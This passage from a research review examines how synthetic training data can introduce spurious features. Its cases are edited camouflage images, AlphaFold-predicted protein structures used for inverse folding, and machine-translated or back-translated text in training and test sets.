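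All the full-size models used the same setting for how strictly to follow the prompt, and tuning it for each model might change the ranking. The tests with patches and depth maps show which kinds of information generated images represent poorly, but not which features the ordinary classifiers relied on.

Zhang and colleagues found the same lack of variety in their generated pictures of casualties. OpenAI's generator and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on a few examples, produced convincing images that looked much alike. Across five injury tasks, no generator consistently beat ordinary distortions of the real photographs.

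### Editing camouflage onto vehicles

Generated images do better when they add a specific feature to real ones. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, had 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles in 15 classes and needed a detector that would recognise camouflaged ones. They used two image-editing models, Flux.2 Dev and Qwen Image Edit, to add foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a covering that alters a vehicle's surface but leaves most of its shape visible. For comparison, they drew plain black bars across the photographs. The test set was 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

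The table gives mAP, averaged over three training runs, as the share of edited images in the training data rises.

| Share of edited images | Flux.2 Dev | Qwen | Black bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| 25% | 61.4 | 69.9 | 62.6 |
| 50% | 55.5 | 61.5 | 62.8 |
| 75% | 48.6 | 63.8 | 57.8 |
| 100% | 30.0 | 54.9 | 54.7 |

At 25%, Qwen's edits raised mAP by 13.1 points, more than twice the gain from black bars, so the detector learned more from realistic camouflage than from hiding part of the vehicle. Its performance on uncamouflaged vehicles did not drop.

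At 100%, every method did worse than with no edited images. Part of this loss has nothing to do with generators, because the detector trained with black bars, which never saw an unobstructed vehicle, also did worse. But between 25% and 100%, mAP fell by 7.9 points with black bars and by 31.4 with Flux. The Flux-trained detector also did poorly on uncamouflaged vehicles, scoring 28.4, compared with 86.6 for the detector trained on real photographs.

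Stein and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned Flux's artefacts. They noticed that the added camouflage was sharper than the photograph around it, but blurring the images raised the score only from 30.0 to 31.4, and a second pass through a diffusion model only to 34.0. Flux also followed its instructions less closely than Qwen and preserved the shape of the vehicles less well, so wrong content could also explain the drop.

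The researchers also removed faulty images, about 10% of the total, and report that this made no meaningful difference. But their results for Flux at 100% are inconsistent. After filtering, the overall score fell to 27.0, yet the scores for the three kinds of camouflage rose from 32.9 to 50.0, from 32.2 to 59.7, and from 57.3 to 65.4. If the camouflage scores are right, filtering helped a great deal.

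The clearest evidence about content comes from multi-spectral camouflage, which Qwen drew poorly, probably because it had seen few examples. The detector's mAP on this type was 67.1 when half the training images were edited, compared with 75.4 when none were. After Qwen was fine-tuned on 14 pairs of images with and without the camouflage, mAP rose to 79.8. The spread between runs was only 1.4 points in both cases.

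Stein et al., Geng et al. and Adamkiewicz et al. each measured a drop in performance and looked for its cause. None identified the feature that the model had learned, whereas for the heart scans it could be identified from the near-zero accuracies.

### A bound on the harm and the benefit

Text-to-image models bring in knowledge from billions of outside pictures, so it is hard to tell what generation itself contributes. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) avoids this problem by training every generator only on the classifier's own training set. It also derives a bound on how poorly the resulting classifier can perform.

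The bound depends on the total variation distance between the distribution $P$ of real labelled images and the distribution $G$ of generated ones:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, G) = \sup_A\, |P(A) - G(A)|.$$

Here $A$ is any set of labelled images, for example all pictures labelled "cat" that have a blurred background. The distance is the largest difference, over all choices of $A$, between the share of real images that fall in $A$ and the share of generated images that do. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Unlike FID, it takes the labels into account.

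Suppose a developer has $n$ real images and adds $\alpha$ generated images for each. Let $R_P(\hat f_\alpha)$ be the expected loss on real data of the classifier trained on the mixture, and $R_P(f^\star)$ the lowest loss that any classifier of the same type could reach. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, and leaving out constant factors,

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_P(\hat f_\alpha) - R_P(f^\star) \lesssim\;& \frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, M\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,G) + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)n}} \\
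&+ \frac{\sqrt{\alpha n}}{1+\alpha}\,\beta\sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{\log n + \alpha\log(\alpha n)}{1+\alpha}\,\beta\log\tfrac{1}{\delta} \\
&+ \frac{M\,\mathcal{T}\log n}{1+\alpha}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + \hat R_\alpha(\hat f_\alpha).
\end{aligned}
$$

$M$ is the largest possible loss for one image, which is 1 if the loss counts mistakes. The first term is the error from training on images that differ from real ones, and it grows with each generated image added. The second is the error from having a limited number of examples, and it shrinks as the training set grows.

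The $\beta$ in the two terms on the middle line measures how much the classifier's loss can change when one training example is replaced. The $\mathcal{T}$ in the next term measures how much the generator's output depends on any single real image, so it is large for a generator that memorises. The last term is the classifier's loss on its own training data.

Generated data should therefore help when the generator is accurate and real images are few. As a rough illustration, suppose $M$, the constants and $\log(1/\delta)$ all equal 1, ignore everything but the first two terms, and add eight generated images per real one. With 100 real images, the second term falls from 0.1 to 0.033, and the total falls only if $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is below about 0.04. With 10,000 real images, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ must be below about 0.004. However, a generator trained on few images is usually less accurate, so the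 two conditions are hard to meet together.

No amount of generated data can lower the loss below $R_P(f^\star)$, so a classifier already close to that value has little to gain.

### Gains without outside data

Kua and Song tested four generators and four classifiers on six datasets. To estimate the distance, they ran 36 classifiers per generator on real and generated test images and took the largest difference in error. The true distance must be at least that large, apart from sampling error. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 with one added image per real image. VAE is a generator with blurry output, and the next three are diffusion models or closely related models. "Distortions" means adding rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of real images instead of generated images.

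| Classifier | Real only | VAE | DDPM | VP-SDE | Flow matching | Distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.66% | 72.62% | 75.93% | 75.85% | 74.92% | 76.85% |
| ViT | 58.69% | 58.97% | 63.06% | 63.07% | 62.40% | 61.29% |
| Swin-T | 58.66% | 58.63% | 63.93% | 64.47% | 63.01% | 61.41% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.92% | 42.48% | 47.32% | 51.43% | 49.60% | 46.55% |
| *Estimated minimum distance* | – | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 | – |

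Both predictions hold here. VP-SDE had the smallest estimated distance and gave the largest gains, while the VAE had the largest distance and gave almost none. ResNet-18 was the best classifier to begin with, and every generator made it slightly worse. The three weaker classifiers gained 1.8 to 4.9 points more from VP-SDE's images than from distortions.

ConvNeXt-V2's score rose from 41.92% to 66.41% with eight generated images per real one, but it also trained for nine times as many steps. Kua and Song found that training with image distortions for the same number of steps achieved most of the largest gains.

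The bound is too loose to predict the size of a gain, or even its direction. On CIFAR-10, with 45,000 real images, the rough calculation above would require a distance below about 0.002 for a gain. VP-SDE's distance was at least 0.03, yet its images raised ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy from 82.52% to 91.94%.

Results on DermaMNIST, a set of skin photographs, were mixed. ResNet-18 rose from 78.35% to 82.83% with VP-SDE's images, compared with 80.42% with distortions, while ViT fell from 77.64% to 72.62% with DDPM's images. One class makes up two-thirds of the real photographs, but the generated images were split equally among seven classes, so the change in class proportions may have affected both results.

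## Proteins: models trained on predicted structures

Predicted protein structures can make poor training data even when they are almost exactly right, whereas many generated photographs failed as training data because they showed the wrong content.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. There are 20 common amino acids, each with its own side chain, and the repeating atoms that link them form the backbone. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the public archive of structures that researchers have measured, for instance with X-rays. In January 2022 it covered fewer than 53,000 of the more than 50 million groups of similar sequences in a large sequence database. The AlphaFold Database (AFDB) has predicted structures for over 214 million sequences. They come from AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind network that computes a structure from a sequence.

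Inverse folding is the opposite task, finding a sequence that will fold into a given backbone. Protein designers use it to turn a shape they want into a molecule they can make. An inverse-folding model learns from known pairs of backbone and sequence, and its usual target metric is sequence recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_i'],$$

where $L$ is the length of the protein, $s_i$ its real amino acid at position $i$ and $s_i'$ the model's choice. Many sequences fold into roughly the same backbone, so even an ideal model would not reach 100%. Guessing from how common each amino acid is gives about 9.5%.

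A model trained on AFDB is trained on real sequences paired with synthetic structures. The structures are the input and the real sequences are the targets, so any artefact is in the input.

### A difference of 0.2 ångström

Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, collected 19,392 proteins that have both a measured structure in the PDB and a prediction in AFDB. They kept only predictions with an average confidence above 70 out of 100. To compare two structures of one protein, researchers lay one over the other and compute the root-mean-square deviation of the $n$ matching atoms:

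$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2}.$$

The average was about 0.2 ångström (Å). A bond between two backbone carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long, so the two versions look nearly identical.

Tan and colleagues then trained inverse-folding models on either the measured structures or the predicted ones, and tested both versions on measured structures from CATH 4.2, a standard collection of protein domains. PiFold recovered 43.76% of the amino acids when trained on measured structures and 17.16% when trained on predicted ones.

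The table gives recovery for five models on two other test sets. One has 1,575 measured structures from a later edition, CATH 4.3. The other has AlphaFold's predictions for the CATH 4.2 proteins.

| Model | Measured test, trained on measured | Measured test, trained on predicted | Predicted test, trained on measured | Predicted test, trained on predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructGNN | 32.62% | 26.04% | 34.21% | 37.83% |
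| GraphTrans | 32.84% | 27.05% | 33.74% | 43.45% |
| GVP | 34.81% | 24.35% | 35.60% | 45.22% |
| ProteinMPNN | 42.33% | 26.48% | 41.87% | 30.48% |
| PiFold | 43.74% | 17.74% | 44.31% | 62.87% |

Both training sets contain the same proteins, so the losses on measured structures must come from the coordinates. Stronger models tended to lose more. PiFold lost 26 points and ProteinMPNN 16, while the two weakest models lost 6 or 7. Tan and colleagues suggest that better models overfit more to regularities in the predicted structures, but the comparison covers only five models, and the tables don't show how much results varied between training runs.

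The models trained on predicted structures also made confident mistakes. Perplexity is roughly the number of amino acids a model is choosing between, and it rises sharply when the model gives the correct one a very low probability. GVP's perplexity on CATH 4.3 was 8.07 after training on measured structures and 16.59 after training on predicted ones. Guessing from natural amino acid frequencies gives a perplexity of about 18 on a similar test set, but the GVP model trained on predicted structures still recovered far more amino acids than such guessing would.

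### Bonds and angles that vary too little

The shape of a backbone depends on the lengths of its bonds and on how far the chain twists at each one. In measured structures, the twist angles spread broadly around a few favoured values, while in AlphaFold's predictions they stay much closer to those values. Bond lengths also vary less in the predictions. For the bond between two backbone carbons, the variance was nearly four times as large in the measured structures, although the average lengths were almost equal (1.525 Å measured, 1.532 Å predicted).

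Some of the extra variation in the PDB is physical and some is probably experimental error, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. A predicted structure can therefore be more regular than its PDB counterpart without being less accurate. But a model trained only on regular backbones has no training examples like the irregular ones in the test.

PiFold's 62.87% on predicted structures is 19 points more than it achieved when both its training and test structures were measured. Excess regularity doesn't fully explain this score, and predicted backbones seem to contain clues to the sequence that measured ones lack. These clues may come from AlphaFold 2's design. It starts from the sequence and, as Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) note in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, places atoms using frames specific to each amino acid. Small differences between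 these frames could reveal which amino acid is at each position. Tan and colleagues did not test this idea or identify which geometric details PiFold used.

A developer who tested PiFold only on held-out predicted structures would have seen it score 62.87% after training on predicted structures and 44.31% after training on measured ones, and would have kept the version that fails on real proteins. Test sets of machine-translated text can mislead developers in the same way.

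In their discussion, Tan and colleagues overlook ProteinMPNN, which is an exception. The version trained on predicted structures did worse than the version trained on measured ones, even when tested on predicted structures, so a mismatch between training and test data can't explain all of the drop in performance.

### The debiasing autoencoder

To correct the predictions, Tan and colleagues built a network called DeSAE. They trained it on measured structures that they had deliberately damaged. In each structure they picked 10% of the amino acids at random and, in each of these, moved one of the four backbone atoms to the average position of the other three:

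$$x'_{i,a^*} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{a \neq a^*} x_{i,a}.$$

The network learned to restore the original structure. Its encoder describes the geometry around each amino acid, and its decoder adjusts each one's position and orientation in several steps. The loss compares the restored structure with the original at several scales, from small fragments to the whole backbone.

Tan and colleagues then ran the AFDB structures through the trained network, DeSAE, which shifted local details towards the patterns of measured structures but hardly changed the overall shapes. They retrained the inverse-folding models on the corrected predictions, and PiFold's recovery on CATH 4.3 rose from 17.74% to 35.38%. Across the five models, correction regained 55% to 68% of the loss. Training DeSAE on the whole PDB instead of about 20,000 structures added less than 0.6 points.

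Correcting the training data lowered PiFold's recovery on predicted structures from 62.87% to 46.35%, but greatly improved it on measured ones. This is what one would expect if the correction removed a spurious feature, and it is the study's best evidence that PiFold had relied on something peculiar to AlphaFold's output.

It is less clear how useful the correction would be in practice. DeSAE learned from measured structures of the same proteins it later corrected, so it may have restored details it had already seen. AFDB is most valuable for proteins whose structures nobody has measured, and the experiment did not test those separately. Tan and colleagues also did not compare DeSAE with adding random noise, which might hide the artefacts in AlphaFold's structures just as well.

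### Inverse-folding models that gained from predictions

Three years earlier, Hsu, Verkuil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning inverse folding from millions of predicted structures*, obtained large gains by training on AlphaFold 2's predictions. They predicted structures for 12 million sequences and mixed them with about 16,000 measured structures from CATH, at a ratio of 80 to 1 in each pass through the data. They tested only on measured structures, and kept whole families of shapes out of the training data to make the test hard.

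| Model | Parameters | Measured structures only | Measured and predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVP-GNN | 1 million | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| GVP-GNN-large | 21 million | 39.2% | 50.8% |
| GVP-Transformer | 142 million | 38.3% | 51.6% |

The small model did worse with predicted structures in its training data, and adding more of them made it worse still. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' result for GVP, a model of the same type. The two larger models overfitted when trained only on measured structures, and gained 12 to 13 points from the predicted ones.

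Tan and colleagues replaced each measured structure with a prediction for the same protein, so their training data gained AlphaFold's artefacts but no new proteins. Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, kept the measured structures and added millions of new sequences. For a large enough model, the benefit of the extra proteins can outweigh the harm from the artefacts.

As precautions, Hsu and colleagues also hid the coordinates where AlphaFold's confidence was below 90, about a quarter of them, and gave the model the confidence score for each amino acid. They shifted the predicted atoms at random by about 0.1 Å, which improved the results slightly. A marker at the start of each sequence indicated whether its structure was measured or predicted. Knowing the source doesn't reveal which amino acid comes next, whereas with the security labels it gave away the class, so the marker simply allows the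 model to handle the two kinds of structure differently.

### AlphaFold 3 and the extended loops

AlphaFold's developers have themselves trained a model on an earlier model's predictions, to suppress an artefact. Many proteins have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts such a region as a long, ribbon-like loop. AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model that starts from randomly placed atoms and produces sharply defined local structure even where the prediction is uncertain. Abramson and colleagues found that it could hallucinate plausible, compact structure in disordered regions.

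To reduce hallucinations, AlphaFold 3's developers used cross-distillation, which means adding another model's predictions to the training data. These came from AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3, a relative of AlphaFold 2 that represents disordered regions as extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. The developers report that this "greatly reduced" the hallucinations and cite results on CAID 2, a benchmark for predicting disorder.

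A disordered region moves between many shapes, so an extended loop does not depict it accurately. Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold 3 predicts static structures, and that running it repeatedly does not reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. The loop is better understood as a drawing convention that biologists have learned to read as a sign that the region has no fixed structure.

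Cross-distillation may have improved the display of disorder more than its detection. AlphaFold 3 must learn something about where disorder occurs to put the loops in the right places. But Abramson and colleagues also say that the hallucinated regions typically had very low confidence scores, so much of that information was probably available already, and the loops made it visible in the structure. Any test that reads disorder from the predicted structure would reward this change. Abramson and colleagues claim that cross-distillation reduced hallucination, and they do not claim that it gave the model a better physical account of disorder.

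The AlphaFold 3 team also changed how the model selects its answer. It usually generates 25 candidate structures, and the ranking now favours those that expose more of their surface, as extended loops do. The team still lists hallucinations among the model's limitations.

Whether a loop counts as an error depends on how people read it. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, defines a hallucination partly as an output that misrepresents its subject under the standard interpretation of such outputs. By that definition, a loop in a disordered region is not a hallucination as long as users know the convention for reading it. Training a downstream model on the coordinates does not convey that convention unless the developers build it in, for instance by hiding uncertain regions as Hsu and colleagues did.

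An outside test gave less favourable results. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared AlphaFold 3's confidence scores with experimental records of disorder for 72 proteins. The two disagreed on 32% of amino acids, and the researchers classed 22% as hallucinations, which included both order predicted in disordered regions and disorder predicted in ordered ones. They judged disorder by the confidence scores rather than the predicted structure, so their result does not show how well the loops work.

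### Judging designs with other predictors

Newer generators produce entirely new proteins, and many of them also learn from predicted structures. Their developers can't make and measure thousands of designs, so they use other models to judge them. The usual score is designability. ProteinMPNN, an inverse-folding model, proposes up to eight sequences $s_1, \dots, s_8$ for a generated backbone $x$, and ESMFold, a structure predictor, folds each one. The design passes if

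$$\min_i\ \text{RMSD}\big(\text{ESMFold}(s_i),\, x\big) < 2\text{ Å}.$$

No measured structure enters this calculation. *SimpleDesign* (2026) still evaluates its generated structures this way.

Many real proteins fail the designability test. Faltings, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *Protein FID*, applied it to 1,024 measured structures newer than ESMFold's training data. A quarter failed, and even more failed when ESMFold folded the proteins' own sequences instead of ProteinMPNN's. By contrast, 99% of structures from the protein generator MultiFlow pass at similar lengths. Faltings and colleagues suggest that such generators are over-optimised for designability. They also cite a project in which only 3% of generated structures succeeded in experiments, despite much higher computed scores.

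A generator can also get a high designability score when its designs lack variety. Proteins contain coiled stretches called alpha helices and flatter ones called beta sheets, and a generator could score well without ever producing a sheet. Faltings and colleagues therefore adapted FID to proteins, using a protein model in place of the image classifier. By this measure, MultiFlow's output was much further from the PDB than a separate sample of measured proteins was. The MultiFlow designs that worsened the FID most were all large bundles of helices. But this FID can't be used to determine whether a particular protein will fold.

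### Training data that the judge has filtered

The judge can also help choose the training data. In *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity*, Reidenbach, Cao and colleagues (2025) used ESMFold to fold the sequences of proteins from a varied subset of AFDB. Only 26.6% of the structures came within 2 Å of AlphaFold's when comparing backbones, and only 19.1% when side chains were included. ColabFold, which runs AlphaFold 2, matched about 65% of a random sample at best. The researchers argue that a generator can't easily learn how sequence relates to structure from pairs on which predictors disagree so much.

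They built a replacement dataset in four steps:

1. They took AFDB structures that AlphaFold had predicted with high confidence.
2. ProteinMPNN wrote four new sequences for each structure.
3. ESMFold folded all four, and the researchers kept the sequence whose fold was closest to the original.
4. They discarded folds in which ESMFold had low confidence.

About 460,000 synthetic sequences with synthetic structures remained. The researchers trained two generators, La-Proteína and Proteína-Atomística, on this set and on the original AFDB subset. The table shows how many of each generator's designs ESMFold reproduced to within 2 Å in two tests. The first test uses the generator's own sequence and includes side chains, while the second uses a single ProteinMPNN sequence and compares only backbones. The last column counts distinct kinds of structure among the designs that passed the first test.

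| Generator and training data | Own sequence | ProteinMPNN sequence | Kinds of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| La-Proteína, AFDB subset | 81.0% | 89.8% | 213 |
| La-Proteína, new dataset | 92.2% | 93.2% | 283 |
| Proteína-Atomística, AFDB subset | 76.8% | 87.6% | 154 |
| Proteína-Atomística, AFDB structures that pass the designability test | 72.2% | 87.2% | 120 |
| Proteína-Atomística, original sequences refolded by ESMFold | 71.0% | 86.0% | 132 |
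| Proteína-Atomística, new dataset | 81.2% | 82.4% | 267 |

The new dataset raised the first score for both generators. But ESMFold was used both to help select the training examples and to evaluate the results, and even the count of distinct structures includes only designs that passed the ESMFold evaluation. The gains may therefore partly reflect closer agreement with ESMFold. Proteína-Atomística's score with ProteinMPNN sequences fell by 5.2 points, so the improvement was not uniform even when measured with ESMFold.

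The two middle rows for Proteína-Atomística count against a simple version of this objection. The generator scored lower when trained on ESMFold structures, or only on AFDB structures that passed the designability test, so imitating the model used for scoring is evidently not enough to score well. However, those two training sets had only about 160,000 examples each, compared with about 600,000 in the AFDB subset, and the smaller size could account for the drop.

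The balance of shapes was also unnatural, despite the greater variety by this count. Designs from both generators averaged 66–70% helix and only 6–10% sheet. Testing the designs with independent predictors could show whether the gains depend on ESMFold, but only laboratory tests can show how many fold as intended.

Other researchers optimise against a predictor directly. In *Protein Inverse Folding From Structure Feedback*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an inverse-folding model to propose sequences for a target structure and a folding model to predict the shape of each. They then trained the inverse-folding model to prefer the sequences that the folding model rated better. They report that repeating this on difficult structures raised the TM-score, a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the target, by an average of 79.5%. Because the folding model provides the reward, the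 inverse-folding model can also improve its score by producing sequences that the folding model wrongly rates highly.

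## Machine-translated text in training and test sets

After training on predicted protein structures, PiFold scored far better on predicted structures than on measured ones. Language models can show the same pattern with translated text. Many test sets in languages other than English are translations of English ones, so a model trained on machine-translated text can score higher on them without getting better at text originally written in those languages.

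*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed this for natural language inference. In this task a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

### Shared words as a clue to entailment

Earlier researchers had found that inference models tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. For example, the premise "The doctor bought a house near the lake" entails the hypothesis "The doctor bought a house" and contains all five of its words.

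Suppose someone translates the premise and the hypothesis separately into Spanish and then back into English. The premise might come back unchanged and the hypothesis as "The physician purchased a home". The premise still entails the hypothesis, but they now share only the words "the" and "a", so a model that relies on shared words becomes less likely to give the right answer.

XNLI, the standard multilingual test set, has this artefact. It consists of 7,500 English examples and their translations into 14 other languages. Professional translators translated the premises and hypotheses independently, so the artefact comes from this separation rather than from machine translation errors. The usual training set, MultiNLI, was originally written in English.

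### The gains on XNLI

Artetxe and colleagues machine-translated the training set into Spanish or Finnish. They trained models on these versions and also translated them back into English to paraphrase the original. Repeated sentences got the same translation each time, so the new sets had no more examples or distinct sentences than the original. This rules out extra data as the reason for any gain.

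They trained RoBERTa, an English language model, and XLM-R, which was pretrained on text in 100 languages. They machine-translated the test examples into English for RoBERTa and tested XLM-R on them in each language. The table shows accuracy on XNLI's development set, averaged over 15 languages and five training runs.

| Training text | RoBERTa, test translated into English | XLM-R, test in each language |
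|---|---|---|
| Original English | 77.7% | 81.0% |
| English, via Spanish | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| English, via Finnish | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| Spanish | – | 82.9% |
| Finnish | – | 83.4% |

XLM-R did best after training in Finnish, which is not one of XNLI's languages, so the gain did not come from training in the test language. On XNLI's separate test set, the best versions beat the previous published results by 4.3 points with translation into English and by 2.8 points without it.

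To test whether the gains extended to untranslated text, the researchers had native speakers write 2,490 new examples in Spanish. Training XLM-R on Finnish text raised its accuracy from 85.5% to 87.1% on XNLI's Spanish translations, but only from 81.0% to 81.1% on the examples written in Spanish. Similarly, training RoBERTa on English that had been translated into Finnish and back lowered its accuracy on original English from 92.1% to 91.4%, but raised it from 78.7% to 80.5% on a human translation of the new Spanish examples into English.

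### How much of the gain comes from the artefact

Artetxe and colleagues attribute the improvement to translation artefacts in general and do not estimate the share due to each one. Their experiment on class balance allows a rough estimate of one part of the improvement. Each of the three answers is correct for a third of the examples, but in languages other than English, XLM-R trained on original English answered "entailment" only 27.0% of the time and "neutral" 37.8%, as one would expect if it was missing the shared words.

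The researchers then adjusted each model's preference for each answer until its predictions matched the true proportions in the evaluation set. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 77.7% to 80.6% when it had trained on original English, but only from 82.3% to 82.8% when it had trained on English via Finnish. The gap shrank from 4.6 points to 2.2, so about half the gain from training on translated text came from fixing the balance of answers. The researchers call using the evaluation set's proportions a form of cheating, but that doesn't matter for a diagnosis.

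They also ran stress tests, sets of English examples that each target one weakness. On examples with misleading shared words, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 80.6% after training on English text translated into Finnish and back. On misleading negation, it rose from 59.1% to 67.8%. But accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on opposites and from 65.7% to 57.2% on reasoning about numbers, perhaps because machine translation alters the exact wording these examples depend on.

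This case is unusual because the spurious feature was in the human-written English, and machine translation weakened it. Artetxe and colleagues accept that one could call this an improvement, but it didn't make the models more accurate on ordinary untranslated text.

Results on question answering fit the same explanation. The people who translated those test sets saw each question together with the passage that answered it, so their wording was more consistent. Training on round-trip translations brought no clear gain when XLM-R was tested directly on these human translations, but it brought a small gain when a machine had first translated the questions and passages separately into English.

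### Back-translation and the tag

Developers of translation systems also train on machine-translated text, mostly through back-translation. An English-to-German translator learns from English sentences paired with their German translations, which are much scarcer than German text alone. The developer therefore trains a second translator from German to English, runs it on German text and pairs each result with the German original. The first translator then trains on synthetic input with a real target, as in inverse folding with predicted structures.

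Suppose the German text contains "Es regnet in Strömen", an idiom that means "It's pouring". A weak translator might turn it into "It rains in streams". The new training pair then matches odd English with natural German. The German is useful because it shows how Germans write. But it also follows the English word for word, and a system trained on millions of such pairs may learn to translate English written by people too literally.

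In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) put a reserved tag in front of every machine-made English sentence. The example becomes the tag followed by "It rains in streams", still paired with "Es regnet in Strömen". Real English sentences have no tag in training or in use, so the system can learn to process the two kinds of input differently.

An earlier method added noise by dropping, blanking and shuffling words, which might turn the sentence into "rains It streams". Its developers believed that noise helped by making the English more varied. Caswell and colleagues suspected that it merely marked the sentence as synthetic. They compared the methods by BLEU, the usual metric for translation:

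$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\!\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right)\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4},$$

where $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in a human reference translation, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference.

| English–German training data | Average BLEU, 2013–2018 test sets |
|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 32.05 |
| With back-translation | 33.12 |
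| With noised back-translation | 34.70 |
| With tagged back-translation | 34.83 |
| Noise on real and synthetic English | 32.07 |
| Noise on both, tag on synthetic English | 33.53 |

The last two rows support their suspicion. When the real English was noisy too, noise no longer showed which sentences were synthetic, and adding the tag brought back about 1.5 points.

Caswell and colleagues also added the tag to real test sentences to see what the system had associated with it. The share of output words copied from the English rose from 8.9% to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% overlap in the back-translated training data. The system had learned at least one flaw of machine-translated text, the copying of source words, but reproduced it less without the tag. *No Language Left Behind*, a much larger multilingual project, later adopted tags too, and its 2022 paper reports further evidence for this explanation.

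*Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) offers another explanation for why the tag works. The German in back-translated pairs is original, while the German in ordinary pairs is often a translation, so the tag may work partly by marking natural German.

### Gains on the wrong half of the test

Translation test sets often mix original text with human translations. In a German–English test, for example, Germans wrote some of the German sentences, while people translated others from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more standardised than original text. This style is known as translationese, and machine translations share some of its traits.

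Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020) scored the two kinds separately in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*. They trained systems for English, German and French on millions of real sentence pairs and 25 million back-translated sentences. The table gives BLEU scores for two of their test sets.

| Test set and training data | All sentences | Original input | Translated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English 2018, real pairs only | 39.3 | 33.0 | 43.4 |
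| with back-translation | 43.9 | 32.0 | 53.8 |
| with tagged back-translation | 43.2 | 33.0 | 50.4 |
| English–French 2014, real pairs only | 36.0 | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| with back-translation | 32.9 | 26.1 | 39.6 |
| with tagged back-translation | 38.2 | 39.7 | 36.5 |

A developer who chose a system by its overall score on the German–English test would pick untagged back-translation, even though it did slightly worse on original text than a system trained without synthetic data. Users mostly want to translate original text. Untagged back-translation lowered BLEU on original input in every test set, by 0.9 to 12.1 points, and adding the tag removed nearly all of the loss.

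Tagging the test sentences lowered BLEU on original input by 2.0 to 11.1 points and raised it on translated input in six of eight tests. The system had evidently learned to treat tagged sentences as translationese.

With only 200,000 real pairs, back-translation improved scores on both kinds of input, and the tag made little difference. Marie and colleagues suggest that back-translations this poor do not much resemble human translations. *Bemba Speech Translation* (2025) describes a system for a language with little data that did slightly better without the tag, after the developers had filtered out weak back-translations.

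### An improvement that BLEU missed

BLEU can also hide a real gain. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) asked professional translators to rate systems trained with and without back-translation. The ratings are standardised, so zero is about average. Each cell shows the score without back-translation, then with it.

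| Direction | BLEU, original input | Human rating, original input | BLEU, translated input | Human rating, translated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 33.7 → 32.3 | −0.18 → −0.05 | 31.3 → 38.9 | −0.01 → 0.10 |
| German–English | 40.3 → 38.6 | −0.07 → 0.03 | 43.0 → 48.7 | 0.06 → 0.13 |
| English–Russian | 31.3 → 31.9 | −0.66 → −0.35 | 40.5 → 50.6 | 0.06 → 0.16 |
| Russian–English | 43.8 → 41.2 | −0.37 → −0.12 | 31.8 → 40.3 | −0.02 → 0.07 |

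By BLEU, back-translation helped only on translated input. The human raters preferred it on both kinds, and by a wider margin on original input.

The BLEU pattern may arise because translated input resembles the synthetic English in the training data. To test this, Edunov and colleagues had people translate original sentences into the other language and back, then gave both versions to the systems. Every system scored higher on the translated versions, but those trained with back-translation gained only 0.3 to 0.9 points more than the others.

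The reference translations matter more. Original inputs have translated references, which read stiffly, while translated inputs have natural ones. Edunov and colleagues commissioned translated references for the translated inputs and scored the same outputs again. The advantage of back-translation shrank from 7.6 points to 2.3 for English–German, and for Russian–English an advantage of 8.5 points became a deficit of 5.7. Back-translation makes the output more natural, which earns little credit when the output is scored against a translated reference. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, likewise argue that the nature of the references matters as well as the choice of metric.

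Some of the losses that Marie and colleagues measured may therefore be harmless, since they used BLEU and had no human ratings. But the BLEU losses that raters contradicted in Edunov and colleagues' study were at most 2.6 points, and a loss of 12.1 is harder to dismiss. The synthetic data also differed. For English–German, Edunov and colleagues sampled back-translations at random, which may have marked them as synthetic much as noise does, whereas Marie and colleagues searched for the most probable translation.

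### Translation data from large language models

Researchers still use back-translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a 1,600-language system whose developers back-translate text and estimate the quality of each result. For languages with almost no translated text, researchers now also ask large language models to write sentence pairs.

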